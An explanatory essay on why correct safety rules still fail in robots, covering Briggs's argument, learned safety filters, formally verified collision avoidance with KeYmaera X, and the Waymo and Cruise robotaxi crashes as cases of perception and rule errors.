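Briggs is more worried about an operator who tries to trick the robot, since that person can spread the trick over several orders. With four movement commands, there are 4¹⁰, or just over a million, possible sequences of ten orders. M1 could ignore nearly all of them by checking each order only when it arrives, because refusing the last one is enough to save the tower. This stops working when an earlier order has already made the facts M1 relies on wrong, as the coat of green paint did. Briggs also gives the example of a robotic weapons platform that, while an enemy attacks, computes millions of ways its operators might misuse it.

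The roboticist Ron Arkin proposed a remedy: letting a human override the governor after entering credentials, so that there is a record of who did it. Briggs thinks this would also deal with the overload. It seems unsuited to the soda can case, because the person with the override is the one who wants the red tower down.

### The argument, premise by premise

Briggs's case can be put in three premises:

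1. A rule acts on descriptions of a situation.
2. Those descriptions come from perception and inference.
3. Perception and inference are incomplete.

It follows, supposedly, that a robot can have a correct rule, apply it correctly and still do what the rule forbids.

A bumper switch that cuts the motor on contact may be an exception to the first premise. It uses no predicates or inference, and roboticists who build machines that react directly to their surroundings seldom run into the frame problem in its logical form. But the switch reacts to pressure, so it would also stop M1 at a green tower that M1 is allowed to knock down. If a rule depends on who owns a tower, the software needs a description of the tower that includes its owner.

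The second premise leaves out a third source, which is what people say or enter into a database. Including it strengthens the argument, because people can be mistaken or lie, and a robot as credulous as the Nao on the desk will then misapply the rule. Letting the sensors overrule the operator helps with colours but not with ownership, which a camera can't detect. Briggs also imagines a robot that stops believing its operator after one unethical order. If the operator had merely mixed up two towers, they couldn't explain the mistake, and the robot would be useless to them. He suggests that the robot should instead say what it expects to happen ("But if I go straight, I will knock down the red tower...") and see whether the person still wants it. He admits that it is hard to judge a speaker's honesty from that speaker's own answers.

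The third premise isn't true if the towers never move and M1 has only four commands, because a patient engineer could write down every outcome. It is true of open settings, where things turn up that no designer listed, and the missing fact may concern the safety behaviour itself. Scheutz's *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures* describes a hypothetical warehouse robot that stops abruptly because a worker has come close. The worker, who was about to dash past, runs into it. The obstacle avoidance worked as intended, but the robot has no predicate for the effect of a sudden stop on somebody in a hurry. It also has no information that it hurt anyone, so it can't learn from the accident.

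Even when all three premises hold, the conclusion depends on where the burden of proof lies. If M1 had to prove each action permissible, as Bringsjord and colleagues proposed, a missing inference rule would delay the operator but leave the red tower intact. The hidden tower could still fall if the proof assumed that only green cans were ahead. If M1 never made that assumption about anything it couldn't see, it would hardly ever move.

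The argument shows that a good rule isn't enough in an open setting, but a thought experiment can't show how often a real robot would fail in this way. In at least one close parallel, *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tested a governor that receives its constraint in words. In a block-stacking task, the governor reliably kept the blocks in the required order. But it did not enforce collision avoidance, and once two or three blocks were in place, the arm increasingly ran into the ones it had already stacked. It was also harder to tell which block was nearest when blocks stood close together, the same kind of factual error that misclassified objects cause on the road.

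### Letting a simulation supply the consequences

One reply to Briggs is that a robot with a physics simulation doesn't need inference rules about towers. It can simulate "go straight" before moving and check which cans fall. Winfield's robots that block a person's path also rely on a simulation.

The reply has some experimental support. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a real robot arm that pulls blocks out of a Jenga tower. The software learned a world model, a program that predicts the results of actions, from 720 recorded attempts, 90 of which were failures, without anyone writing down the physics. Before each movement, the model predicts the result. If the tower would then be in danger of collapse even with the best possible handling, the software substitutes a safer movement.

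A learned model can also make confident but wrong predictions about situations absent from its training data. Seo and colleagues therefore trained several predictors side by side and treated strong disagreement between them as a danger in itself. When they replayed 50 attempts that had originally ended in collapse, the failure rate was 0.08 with the disagreement check and 0.82 without it, so most of the protection came from detecting when the simulation was unreliable. The blocks were always in roughly the same arrangement. The system can't reliably protect a tower built in an entirely different way, although it can detect that the tower is unfamiliar and stop. Seo and colleagues do not claim to guarantee against failure.

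A simulation also contains only the objects that have been put into it, so it can leave out the tower behind the tower. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) reports that video generation models, which developers increasingly treat as simulators of the world, still make errors about solidity and object permanence (the fact that a hidden thing continues to exist).

Simulating everything would be too slow, so the software has to choose what to include, and this choice brings back the frame problem. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, describe the paradox that one has to run the full simulation to know exactly how much a simplified one loses. Their method starts with almost nothing, simulates one step, looks for objects near the predicted path, adds those and continues. It predicted fairly well how people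 plan a route through a maze and judge where a falling ball will land. It would handle a visible red tower in M1's path well. But in both tasks, objects affected each other only at close range and the whole scene could be looked up at any time, so the hidden tower remains a problem.

Davis and Marcus (2015), however, argue in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models* that simulation makes up at most a small part of how people reason about physical things, because much of that reasoning is impossible or very inefficient to do by simulation. People can tell that a tower in a locked room next door is safe from M1 without simulating M1's journey.

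Finally, a simulation predicts where the cans will land, but people still have to decide which outcomes count as harm. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a robot arm trained not to spill an open bag of Skittles, with a system that could stop a human operator from lifting the bag too sharply. The researchers labelled the failures in the training recordings by hand. M1's programmer could label fallen towers the same way and get KnocksDown from the simulation. Owns would still have to come from a record that somebody keeps up to date, because a red tower falls the same way whoever owns it.

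## Proving that a moving robot will not hit anything

M1 needed a record of who owned the red tower to protect it, but a rule against collisions needs only distances, speeds and the strength of the robot's brakes, all of which fit into equations. In the corridor example, the programmer picked half a metre as the distance at which a box counts as "ahead". In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2017) calculated what that distance has to be and proved, with a computer checking every step, that a robot that keeps to it does not collide.

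The proof first needed a definition of "does not collide". A trolley can roll into a robot that is parked in a corner, and no rule in the robot's software can prevent that. The goal was therefore to rule out every collision for which the robot is to blame, and blame can be defined in more than one way.

### Four versions of "do not collide"

In the table, d is the distance to the nearest obstacle, v the robot's speed and V the obstacle's top speed. The obstacle needs up to τ seconds to react and can brake at b_o or harder.

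| Version | What the robot guarantees | Who is to blame for a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Static safety | d > 0 always, as long as obstacles never move | The robot |
| Passive safety | v ≠ 0 → d > 0 | The obstacle, because it ran into a robot that was standing still |
| Passive friendly safety | v ≠ 0 → d > V²/(2b_o) + τV | The obstacle, because it had room to stop and didn't |
| Passive orientation safety | v ≠ 0 → d > 0 for obstacles the robot could see when it chose its path | The robot for what it could see, the obstacle if it came from outside that area |

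Passive safety has a loophole. A robot can pull out in front of a cyclist and stop, and if the cyclist then hits it, the crash counts as the cyclist's fault because the robot was standing still. Mitsch, Ghorbal and Platzer write in *On Provably Safe Obstacle Avoidance for Autonomous Robotic Ground Vehicles* (2013) that such a robot may "go kamikaze and stop in unsafe places".

Passive friendly safety closes the loophole by making the robot leave enough room for the other party to brake. The proof shows first that the robot always keeps this gap, and second that an obstacle starting at that distance can stop in time. The second part assumes that the obstacle moves straight ahead, so the robot can't rely on it to swerve.

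Passive orientation safety relaxes passive safety for robots that can't see all the way round. Under passive safety, a robot has to stop when something comes close behind it, even if driving on would widen the gap. That may be right among pedestrians, who can turn in any direction, but it is unhelpful in a traffic lane. The relaxed version makes the robot responsible only for what it can see. But the robot must always be able to stop inside the area it can see, because something may be standing just beyond it.

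The choice between these versions is a moral one, since each leaves the people nearby a different share of the work of avoiding a collision. The choice of numbers is also moral. If an engineer sets τ to the reaction time of a healthy adult, the robot will leave too little room for a slower person, and under the definition that person is to blame for the crash.

### How much distance is enough

The robot's software makes a decision, and up to e seconds pass before it can make another. In the worst case it has just decided to accelerate at A. The distance it needs then has two parts:

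1. During the interval it travels ve + Ae²/2, and its speed rises to v + Ae.
2. It then brakes at b, which takes a further (v + Ae)²/(2b).

Adding the two and rearranging gives the safe distance for a fixed obstacle:

D = v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Ae²/2 + ev)

The whole manoeuvre lasts e + (v + Ae)/b seconds. In that time, an obstacle moving at its top speed V straight towards the robot covers V(e + (v + Ae)/b), so passive safety requires adding this distance to D.

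Suppose a robot drives at 1 m/s, accelerates at 1 m/s², brakes at 2 m/s² and decides every 0.1 seconds. If it accelerates for one interval and then brakes, it travels 0.105 m while reaching 1.1 m/s and another 0.3025 m while braking. It therefore stops after 0.41 m and 0.65 seconds. A person walking at up to 1.5 m/s covers 0.975 m in that time, so the robot needs 1.38 m. The half-metre threshold from the corridor would be enough for the box but far too short for someone walking towards the robot.

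The same robot needs these distances under other assumptions:

| Situation | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| Fixed obstacle, ignoring the control interval | 0.25 m |
| Fixed obstacle | 0.41 m |
| Person walking at up to 1.5 m/s | 1.38 m |
| The same, with the brakes at half strength on a slippery floor | 2.51 m |
| The same with full brakes, plus room for the person to stop | 2.70 m |

The last row assumes that the person takes half a second to react and slows down at 2 m/s². The first row corresponds to the dynamic window algorithm, a navigation method from 1997 on which Mitsch and colleagues based their robot. Its original condition lets a robot drive at any speed from which it can brake in time, but leaves out the delay before the brakes come on. It would therefore accept a speed of 1 m/s a quarter of a metre from a wall, whereas the proof requires another 16 centimetres.

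In the notation of the corridor rule, the result is:

d ≤ D → Forbidden(accelerate)

The robot may always brake. If the software finds no safe new path, the robot brakes along its present one, which the previous check showed to be clear. The software must therefore prove that a movement is safe before the robot makes it, as Bringsjord and colleagues wanted, but the proof covers only obstacles that the sensors report.

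The formula leaves a safety margin that is sometimes larger than necessary. A robot driving at 4 m/s around a circle 2 m in circumference completes two laps in a second and never gets more than about 0.64 m from its starting point, but the formula still leaves room for 4 m of travel in that second. Mitsch and colleagues also proved a version that uses the obstacle's distance from the circle itself.

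### Covering every run

To cover every case, not only the tested ones, Mitsch and colleagues used differential dynamic logic, a logic for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. They describe the robot and its surroundings as a small program in which some steps are ordinary commands and others are differential equations for motion. The program can also leave choices open. For example, it assigns the obstacle an arbitrary velocity and continues only if the speed is at most V. This covers a person who walks slowly, turns back or runs at the robot, provided their speed never exceeds V.

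The statement to prove has this form:

Start → [(obstacle; robot; motion)*] Safe

The star means that the three steps repeat any number of times, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". Angle brackets would instead mean "after at least one run".

Since there is no limit on the number of rounds, a prover can't go through them one at a time. It needs a loop invariant, a statement that holds before the first round and that no round can make false. For fixed obstacles the invariant is d > v²/(2b), which means that the robot always has room to brake. Reduced to a straight line, the argument runs as follows:

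1. The invariant holds at the start, because the robot is standing still and not touching anything.
2. One round preserves it. If the robot brakes, every centimetre it travels takes at most a centimetre off the gap and exactly a centimetre off the remaining braking distance. If it accelerates, the software has first checked that the gap exceeds D, which leaves room for a full interval of acceleration and the braking afterwards.
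3. It implies safety, because v²/(2b) is never negative and d is therefore always above zero.

The real proof also covers curved paths, where the equations are harder to solve, so it relies on simpler facts, such as that the robot can't leave a square of a certain size around its last position. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic, breaks the program down until only statements about real numbers remain, which a known procedure can prove or disprove. For static safety, people wrote 12 lines of hints, and the prover expanded them into 30,355 steps in 89 seconds. Passive orientation safety took 173,989 steps and about 17 minutes.

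A, b, e and V stay as symbols throughout the proof, so a single proof covers all their values, while model checking covers one particular model at a time.

An attempted proof can also expose a bad design. KeYmaera's *Case Study* describes a control algorithm for a robot that gives surgeons force feedback during surgery at the base of the skull. Researchers proved that the algorithm was unsafe in general and worked out exactly what could go wrong. They then designed a new algorithm and proved it safe for all possible inputs.

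### When the real robot departs from the model

Mitsch and colleagues acknowledge that their proof guarantees the robot's safety only if the model fits reality. That fit still has to be validated for each robot and each building. The model treats the robot as a point on a flat floor and enlarges the obstacles to account for the robot's size. It assumes that the brakes deliver at least b, that the software decides at least every e seconds and that nobody moves faster than V. Engineers can allow for some error, provided it has a known bound. For instance, an uncertainty of 5 centimetres about the robot's position adds 5 centimetres to the safe distance.

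A runtime monitor checks such assumptions while the robot drives. The one that Mitsch and colleagues use, ModelPlex, compares the values measured at one moment with those measured at the next and tests whether any run of the model could lead from the first to the second. Running the model itself would be too slow, so the prover derives a list of arithmetic conditions in advance. For passive safety, the conditions on the robot's decisions include these:

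- the obstacle's measured speed is at most V;
- the robot has chosen to brake fully, to stay put if it was already standing still, or to accelerate with a gap larger than the safe distance.

If a condition fails, the monitor triggers an emergency action such as stopping the robot or cutting its power.

Such an action can come too late. Suppose someone runs at the example robot at 3 m/s, twice the assumed maximum. The monitor detects the excess speed and the robot brakes, but the safe distance at that speed is 2.36 m. If the runner comes round a corner only 1.5 m away, the two can collide while the robot is still moving.

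Nor does the monitor help with the glass door from the corridor, because it works from the same sensor readings as the controller.

Monitoring is nonetheless practical for robots too complicated to verify in advance. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, reports that it has worked on real one-armed and two-armed robots, though it gives weaker guarantees than a proof before deployment.

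### Safe because it never moves

A robot that is never switched on satisfies all four versions, as it does the corridor rule. Mitsch and colleagues therefore also proved liveness properties, which state that something good eventually happens.

In their first liveness theorem, the robot drives along a straight lane without obstacles. It can reach a target area and never overshoots it, provided the area is long enough for the robot's approach speed. With the brakes and control interval from the example, a robot approaching at 0.5 m/s needs a target area a little over 11 centimetres long. "Can reach" means that at least one run gets there, since the model also allows runs in which the robot just keeps braking. For a stricter controller that brakes only when necessary, they proved that the robot always arrives before a suitably chosen deadline.

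In another theorem, the robot has to get across an intersection while an obstacle crosses its path. No robot could get across if the obstacle stopped in the middle, so the theorem assumes that the obstacle keeps moving at some minimum speed. Neither theorem covers a robot moving through a crowd.

In a crowd, the required safe distance can keep a robot from moving at all. The example robot needs 23 centimetres between itself and every person around it before it may start moving. To keep driving at 1 m/s, it needs an empty square about 2.8 m wide, and people in a busy station don't leave that much space. Mitsch and colleagues calculated how fast various robots could pass through a door with 0.25 m of clearance. They got a speed of zero for a robot with A and b of 2 m/s² and an interval of 0.1 seconds, among people who move at up to 2 m/s.

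When a crowd is dense enough, the planner rates every path as unsafe, and the robot stops or shuffles about on the spot, even though people would have let it through. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. It happens because the safety proof relies on the worst-case assumption that each person might walk straight at the robot at top speed, whereas real pedestrians mostly step aside. A planner that expects them to step aside will get through more often, but its safety then depends on their cooperation.

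Mitsch and colleagues suggest the less drastic remedy of adjusting the bounds to current conditions. If everyone nearby is walking at no more than 0.5 m/s, the example robot needs only 0.73 m instead of 1.38 m. However, the safety proof then no longer covers a child who breaks into a run.

Stopping can also do harm. A robot that has stopped in a doorway satisfies passive safety for as long as it stands there, because the rule doesn't account for people who can't get past.

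### Standards that allow contact

Mitsch and colleagues point out that the informal requirement "do not collide" does not specify whether a slow bump counts as a collision. It does in their theorems, but factory safety standards allow some bumps.

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Both of its parts came out in new editions in 2025, after what The Robot Report describes as nearly eight years of work. DIN's *ISO 10218-2* (2025) lists the February 2025 edition of Part 2, on robot applications and robot cells, as current. Part 2 now includes the content of ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work alongside people, although ANSI's *Collaborative Industrial Robotic Package* still contains the 2016 specification as a separate document. IBF Solutions, a consultancy, lists three types of collaboration:

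- Hand-guided control, where a person leads the robot by hand.
- Speed and separation monitoring, where the robot slows down or stops as a person comes near.
- Power and force limiting, where contact between robot and person can occur.

Speed and separation monitoring follows the same idea as the safe-distance formula. Power and force limiting replaces the condition d > 0 with the requirement that the force and pressure of any contact stay below set limits. These biomechanical limits, which concern what the human body can take, are the basis for designing such workplaces safely, according to *More safety for humans and machines*, an article from the industrial sensor maker SICK.

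This avoids the freezing problem, since an arm that may touch people doesn't have to stop whenever someone reaches past it. But it requires information that a distance sensor can't provide. How hard a contact will be depends on the robot's speed and moving mass. The pressure also depends on the shape of whatever makes contact, so the same push does more damage through a sharp edge than through a padded surface. A gripper that meets the limits when empty may exceed them when it holds a screwdriver.

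Allowing harmless bumps so that people and robots can work together is reasonable in a factory, where an employer can assess the task and train the staff. It is less clearly reasonable in a hospital corridor, where the person might be frail and has not agreed to be bumped.

### Robots with learned controllers

The theorems of Mitsch and colleagues apply to any controller that stays within the permitted choices, however it picks among them. This makes the method useful for neural networks, whose decisions an engineer cannot check by reading code.

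Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, explain the options with a toy car on a line. The car is at position p, must keep p above zero and sets its velocity v directly, at least once every T seconds. A choice of v is safe if p + Tv > 0. Engineers can use this condition in three ways:

- Monitor the network, and switch to a simple fallback controller whenever its choice fails the condition.
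- Shield it. Many networks give each possible action a probability, so the software can take the most probable action that passes.
- Verify it in advance, by proving that for every p above zero the network's output passes. This takes a lot of computing, but the car can then drive without a monitor on the network.

Prebet and colleagues applied this approach to a simulated car on a single motorway lane with other cars ahead or behind. They proved that a car which meets the derived conditions never collides, however long the trip, even if its reaction time and braking power vary within bounds. They then examined two networks trained in a standard driving simulator and found many situations in which the networks act unsafely. The proof was sound, but the simulator differed from the written specification in several respects. They tried to fix these mismatches and consider the remaining failures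 a sign of problems in the training environment.

If a shield's bounds are fixed, they have to cover the worst case for everything its designers don't know. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, developed shields that become more permissive as the machine gathers data. In one of their examples, a train has to stop before a certain point, but nobody has measured exactly how its brakes respond to commands. The shield starts with a pessimistic estimate, then raises it as measurements come in and lets the train brake later. The proof requires that new information never turns a state the shield counted as safe into an unsafe one. Because the measurements are noisy, the overall guarantee is probabilistic.

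Other researchers have the robot learn the model as well. In *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026), the software first learns how the robot moves, then learns a controller that imitates examples, and finally learns a barrier, which is a function that separates the states in which the robot can stay safe from the rest. The software enforces safety as a constraint while the robot moves, rather than treating it as a term in a training score. But the barrier is learned from simulations in the learned model, so any error in that model carries over to the barrier. The paper includes a theorem on how the errors of the separate parts add up.

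When a robot's motion is learned, reaching the goal can be harder to guarantee than avoiding obstacles. *Safe and Stable Neural Network Dynamical Systems for Robot Motion Planning* (2025) presents a system that learns movements from demonstrations, along with barriers that fit closely around obstacles, and tests it on a robot arm that draws. The arm is guaranteed to reach the goal only if it starts within a region around it, and the size of that region is unknown.

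None of these guarantees helps if the robot fails to detect the obstacle. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) therefore includes perception errors in the model. A neural network predicts whether the robot is about to collide with another one, and the model includes the network's rates of missed collisions and false alarms. The requirement changes from "no collision" to a probability that the robot finishes its task without one. If the network misses one in twenty impending collisions, a robot that always drives on when the network predicts no danger will hit the other robot in that one case. The controller can reduce collisions further only by sometimes stopping when the network predicts no danger, and most of those stops will be unnecessary.

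## Robotaxis that struck poles, gates and a pedestrian

In the obstacle-avoidance proofs, everything the sensors report counts as an obstacle. A car on a public road can't work that way, because it would brake for every plastic bag and the car behind might run into it. Its software has to estimate which objects matter, and that estimate can be wrong. In 2024, the software of Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, underestimated how much a utility pole mattered.

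### A pole with a low damage score

On 21 May 2024 an empty Waymo car was driving through an alley in Phoenix, Arizona, to pick up a passenger. Yellow stripes on both sides of the alley marked the path for vehicles. As the car pulled over, it hit a pole at 8 mph, according to The Robot Report. The pole stood at road level, with no kerb to set it apart, Traffic Technology Today reported. The crash damaged the car but hurt nobody.

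Carmakers report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to hold together for such a collision:

1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
2. The perception software gave the pole a low damage score.
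3. The pole was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over.
4. Nothing else stood near the pole that the car would have avoided.

The second condition means that the software did detect the pole, since it can't score an object it hasn't detected. The filing doesn't define "damage score", but the name suggests an estimate of how much damage a collision with the object would do. In the notation of the corridor rule, the car's rule would look roughly like this:

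InPath(x) ∧ DamageScore(x) > threshold → Forbidden(drive on)

This formula is a reconstruction, and the real software may weigh the score against other costs instead of comparing it with a threshold. Either way, a score that is too low keeps the rule from applying, just as a false predicate would.

The other conditions explain why Waymo's cars didn't hit poles all the time. The cars probably avoided many poles for reasons that had little to do with how the software rated them. A road edge on the map would have kept the car away from the pole whatever the pole's score, and so would a rubbish bin beside the pole, if the car had steered round the bin.

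Waymo's software update improved the response to poles and similar permanent objects, and its map update added hard road edges beside them. By 6 June, 16 days after the crash, every affected car had both updates. ABC News' *Waymo recalls more than 600 self-driving vehicles for software, map updates* put the number of cars at 672, the entire fleet. In the map update, Waymo supplied a missing fact by hand, much as M1's programmer recorded who owned each tower. The map update doesn't help with a pole put up after the last survey, so the car depends on the software update to avoid it.

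Correcting the facts while keeping the rule shows whether the rule or the perception failed. With a high score for the pole, the reconstructed rule would have stopped the car, so the perception was at fault. Even with the faulty facts, the car would have avoided the pole under a rule to avoid every solid object regardless of its score, but it would also have stopped for empty cardboard boxes. Relying on a score is reasonable for a car in traffic, but the rule can then fail when the score is wrong.

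### Gates and chains

A week before the pole crash, NHTSA had opened an investigation into Waymo after 22 reports of unexpected driving. The agency listed collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles, and cases where cars seemed to disobey traffic signals or signs. In a letter to Waymo, *Information Request ID PE24016-2*, it noted that several collisions were with clearly visible objects that it would expect a competent driver to avoid.

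Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024. None caused an injury. The filing attributes the collisions to how the software either detected the barrier or reacted after detecting it. A detection error would be a failure of perception, while a wrong reaction could be a failure of the rule. The filing doesn't identify which cause applied to which collision, and it doesn't mention damage scores.

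Either explanation is plausible for a chain or a gate. A chain across a driveway is thin and hides little of what is behind it, so software could miss it or treat the path as clear. A closed gate is easier to see, but the car may keep driving towards it if the software predicts that it will open.

Waymo was already working on the problem when the investigation began. It released the final software update on 7 November 2024 and had installed it on the whole fleet by 26 December. The formal recall of 1,212 vehicles followed in May 2025. According to the filing, the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, which does not mean it eliminated them.

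NHTSA closed its Waymo investigation in July 2025. *NHTSA Closes Waymo Investigation* (2025), a note by the law firm Husch Blackwell, lists 22 incidents, including 17 collisions, and no reported injuries. *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators* lists 367 reports and 109 crashes, one of which caused an injury. The law firm apparently counted only the reports that started the investigation.

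These filings give at least a rough idea of how often a car with a correct rule against collisions fails because it lacks a fact. Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025, according to NHTSA, so 16 collisions with barriers are few, even allowing for the miles it drove after the update. But the cars had been trained and tested for public roads, and they hit gates and chains that people see easily.

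### The Cruise crash, second by second

A far more serious crash in San Francisco on the evening of 2 October 2023 involved an empty car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, and a pedestrian whom another car had hit first. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, investigated for Cruise, which filed a partly redacted copy of the analysis with a Californian regulator (Cruise, 2024). In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) merged the analysis's several timelines and criticised the car's design.

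In the table, time zero is the moment when the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

| Seconds | What happened | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | The light turns green for the Cruise car and for a Nissan in the lane to its left | 0 |
| −7.9 | A pedestrian steps onto the crossing at the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
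| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane, because oncoming traffic blocks her way | about 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 | The Cruise software loses track of her and from then on recognises her only intermittently | about 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software sends commands to brake and steer | 19.1 mph |
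| 0 | The front bumper hits her, and the left front wheel then runs over her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop | 0 |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her underneath | rising to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | The software registers that one rear wheel is out of step with the others and begins to stop the car | slowing |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, about 20 feet further on | 0 |

The woman survived, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The Nissan's driver fled. On 24 October California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. Cruise acknowledged that one of the state's reasons was the company's failure to disclose the dragging when it met officials the day after the crash.

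The car was moving when it hit her, so it did not meet even the standard of passive safety, though it may not have been able to. Exponent calculated that to avoid hitting her, the software had to request braking by the moment she landed in the lane, 0.78 seconds before contact. A car that reacted only to her landing would therefore have had to react instantly. The Cruise car took about half a second to react. Exponent assumed that a human driver would need 1.1 to 1.6 seconds even for a hazard they expected, and concluded that a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too.

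Exponent also concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting the pedestrian. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation, because the Nissan hit her more than two seconds before the last moment when the car could have braked in time, and two seconds is a long time for a computer. Koopman bases his argument on the 0.78-second figure. He thinks the car had enough time to avoid her if it had responded immediately to her presence in its lane.

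### Slowing down for someone who isn't in the way

The software was tracking both the pedestrian and the Nissan, and 4.8 seconds before contact their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. But the planner checked only whether either path would cross the robotaxi's. It did not check whether the Nissan might hit the pedestrian, or where she would land if it did. M1 similarly did not account for one object hitting another when the green tower toppled into the red one.

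Koopman also objects to what the car did several seconds earlier. While the pedestrian was crossing its lane, the car more than doubled its speed, because a machine-learned model correctly predicted that she would be out of the lane when it arrived. A rule that forbids only collisions permits this. Koopman points out that Californian law also requires a driver approaching someone on a crossing to slow down or take other action as necessary to keep that person safe. Whether the car broke that law depends on what was "necessary", but a slower car would have had more time to react to whatever happened next.

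Here the car's perception was mostly adequate, but its rule was too narrow. It needed a rule about caution, such as "slow down near a person, even if your path looks clear". Such rules are harder to write than rules about distance, because the writer has to decide what counts as near and how slow is slow enough.

In January 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether a Waymo car had exercised appropriate caution before it struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The car had no safety operator, and the child had run across the street from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo reported minor injuries. The collision happened within two blocks of the school during drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

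Passive orientation safety is the version of the collision rule that holds a robot responsible only for what it can see. Under it, the blame could fall on the child, who came from a hidden area. NHTSA is asking whether the car should have driven as if there were children it couldn't see. To do that, the software would have to infer from a crossing guard and a row of double-parked cars that a child its sensors haven't detected may be about to appear, and then accept a slower trip.

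In 2025, NHTSA investigated a Waymo car that had driven around a stopped school bus, past its extended stop arm, while students were getting off on the other side. A rule against collisions allows this as long as the path is clear. The law is more cautious and requires drivers to stop even then, because a child may step out from in front of the bus. Given how many miles Waymo's cars drive, NHTSA considered it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before.

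### How the car misread the impact

The Cruise car made its worst mistake after it had stopped. Its collision software detected an impact and, to choose a response, used the positions of objects tracked just before contact to work out where the car had been hit. But the pedestrian was lying so close to the front of the car that the car's body hid most of her from the lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light. They detected only one raised leg, bent outwards towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact.

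The response depended on that classification. Reduced to the part that mattered here, the rules were:

FrontImpact → emergency stop

SideImpact → stop in the outermost lane

The real software considered more variables, and Cruise redacted many of the details. Stopping in the outermost lane is meant to achieve what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman notes that, despite the name, the risk need not be minimal. Moving over was also pointless here, because the car was already in the outermost lane. The map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the spot and the car moved on a twentieth of a second after stopping.

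While the car was dragging her, a camera on its left side showed her feet and lower legs. The software detected the legs briefly but never classified or tracked them. Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. A check on the wheels ended the dragging. The trapped woman's body resisted the car's motion, one rear wheel stopped rotating in step with the others, and the software treated this as a malfunction. Without that check, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

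Exponent concluded that the root cause was the software misclassifying the collision as a side impact, and that the map error contributed. Both were errors of fact. If the software had registered a frontal impact, its rules would have triggered an emergency stop and the car would have stayed where it was.

The rules were also at fault. Exponent found that losing track of her as a pedestrian made no difference at this stage, because after a collision the software treated anything other than a vehicle or a large object as a person. The rules therefore allowed the car to hit what it treated as a possible person and drive on without knowing where that person was. The car would not have dragged her if it had had the right facts, or if it had followed a simpler rule, "after any collision, stay put", even with the wrong ones.

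Koopman argues that after a crash, the car shouldn't move until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone who may be underneath it, and that it should at least wait briefly for remote staff. He suspects that Cruise's designers had reasons to choose otherwise, since the company had faced heavy criticism over stranded robotaxis that blocked traffic. Blocking a lane causes real problems, especially for ambulances, but they are small compared with driving on over an injured person, and waiting only a minute or so would have avoided most of them. Exponent's own comparison supports Koopman: an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

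### A rule for after the collision

"After any collision, stay put" is a contrary-to-duty rule, of the kind that van der Torre and Tan analyse, because it applies only after the ban on collisions has been broken. The obvious way to write both rules in standard deontic logic leads to a contradiction.

Let c stand for "there is a collision" and s for "the car stays put", meaning that it remains standing in its lane. The four statements are:

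1. Ought(¬c): there ought to be no collision.
2. Ought(¬c → ¬s): it ought to be that, if there is no collision, the car does not stay put. A car that has hit nothing shouldn't block the lane.
3. c → Ought(s): if there is a collision, the car ought to stay put.
4. c: there has been a collision.

Each seems reasonable, and together they describe a situation that occurs on real roads. The derivation takes four more lines:

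| Line | Statement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Ought(¬c) → Ought(¬s) | Line 2 and the axiom that carries obligations across an implication |
| 6 | Ought(¬s) | Lines 1 and 5 |
| 7 | Ought(s) | Lines 3 and 4 |
| 8 | ¬Ought(¬s) | Line 7 and the axiom that rules out contradictory obligations |

Lines 6 and 8 contradict each other, a result known as Chisholm's paradox. In Chisholm's original 1963 example, Jones ought to go to the aid of his neighbours; Bringsjord and colleagues used a version with a surgeon. The contradiction would be dangerous in a robot that acts only when it has a proof that the action is permissible. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover could show that every action is permissible, including driving on.

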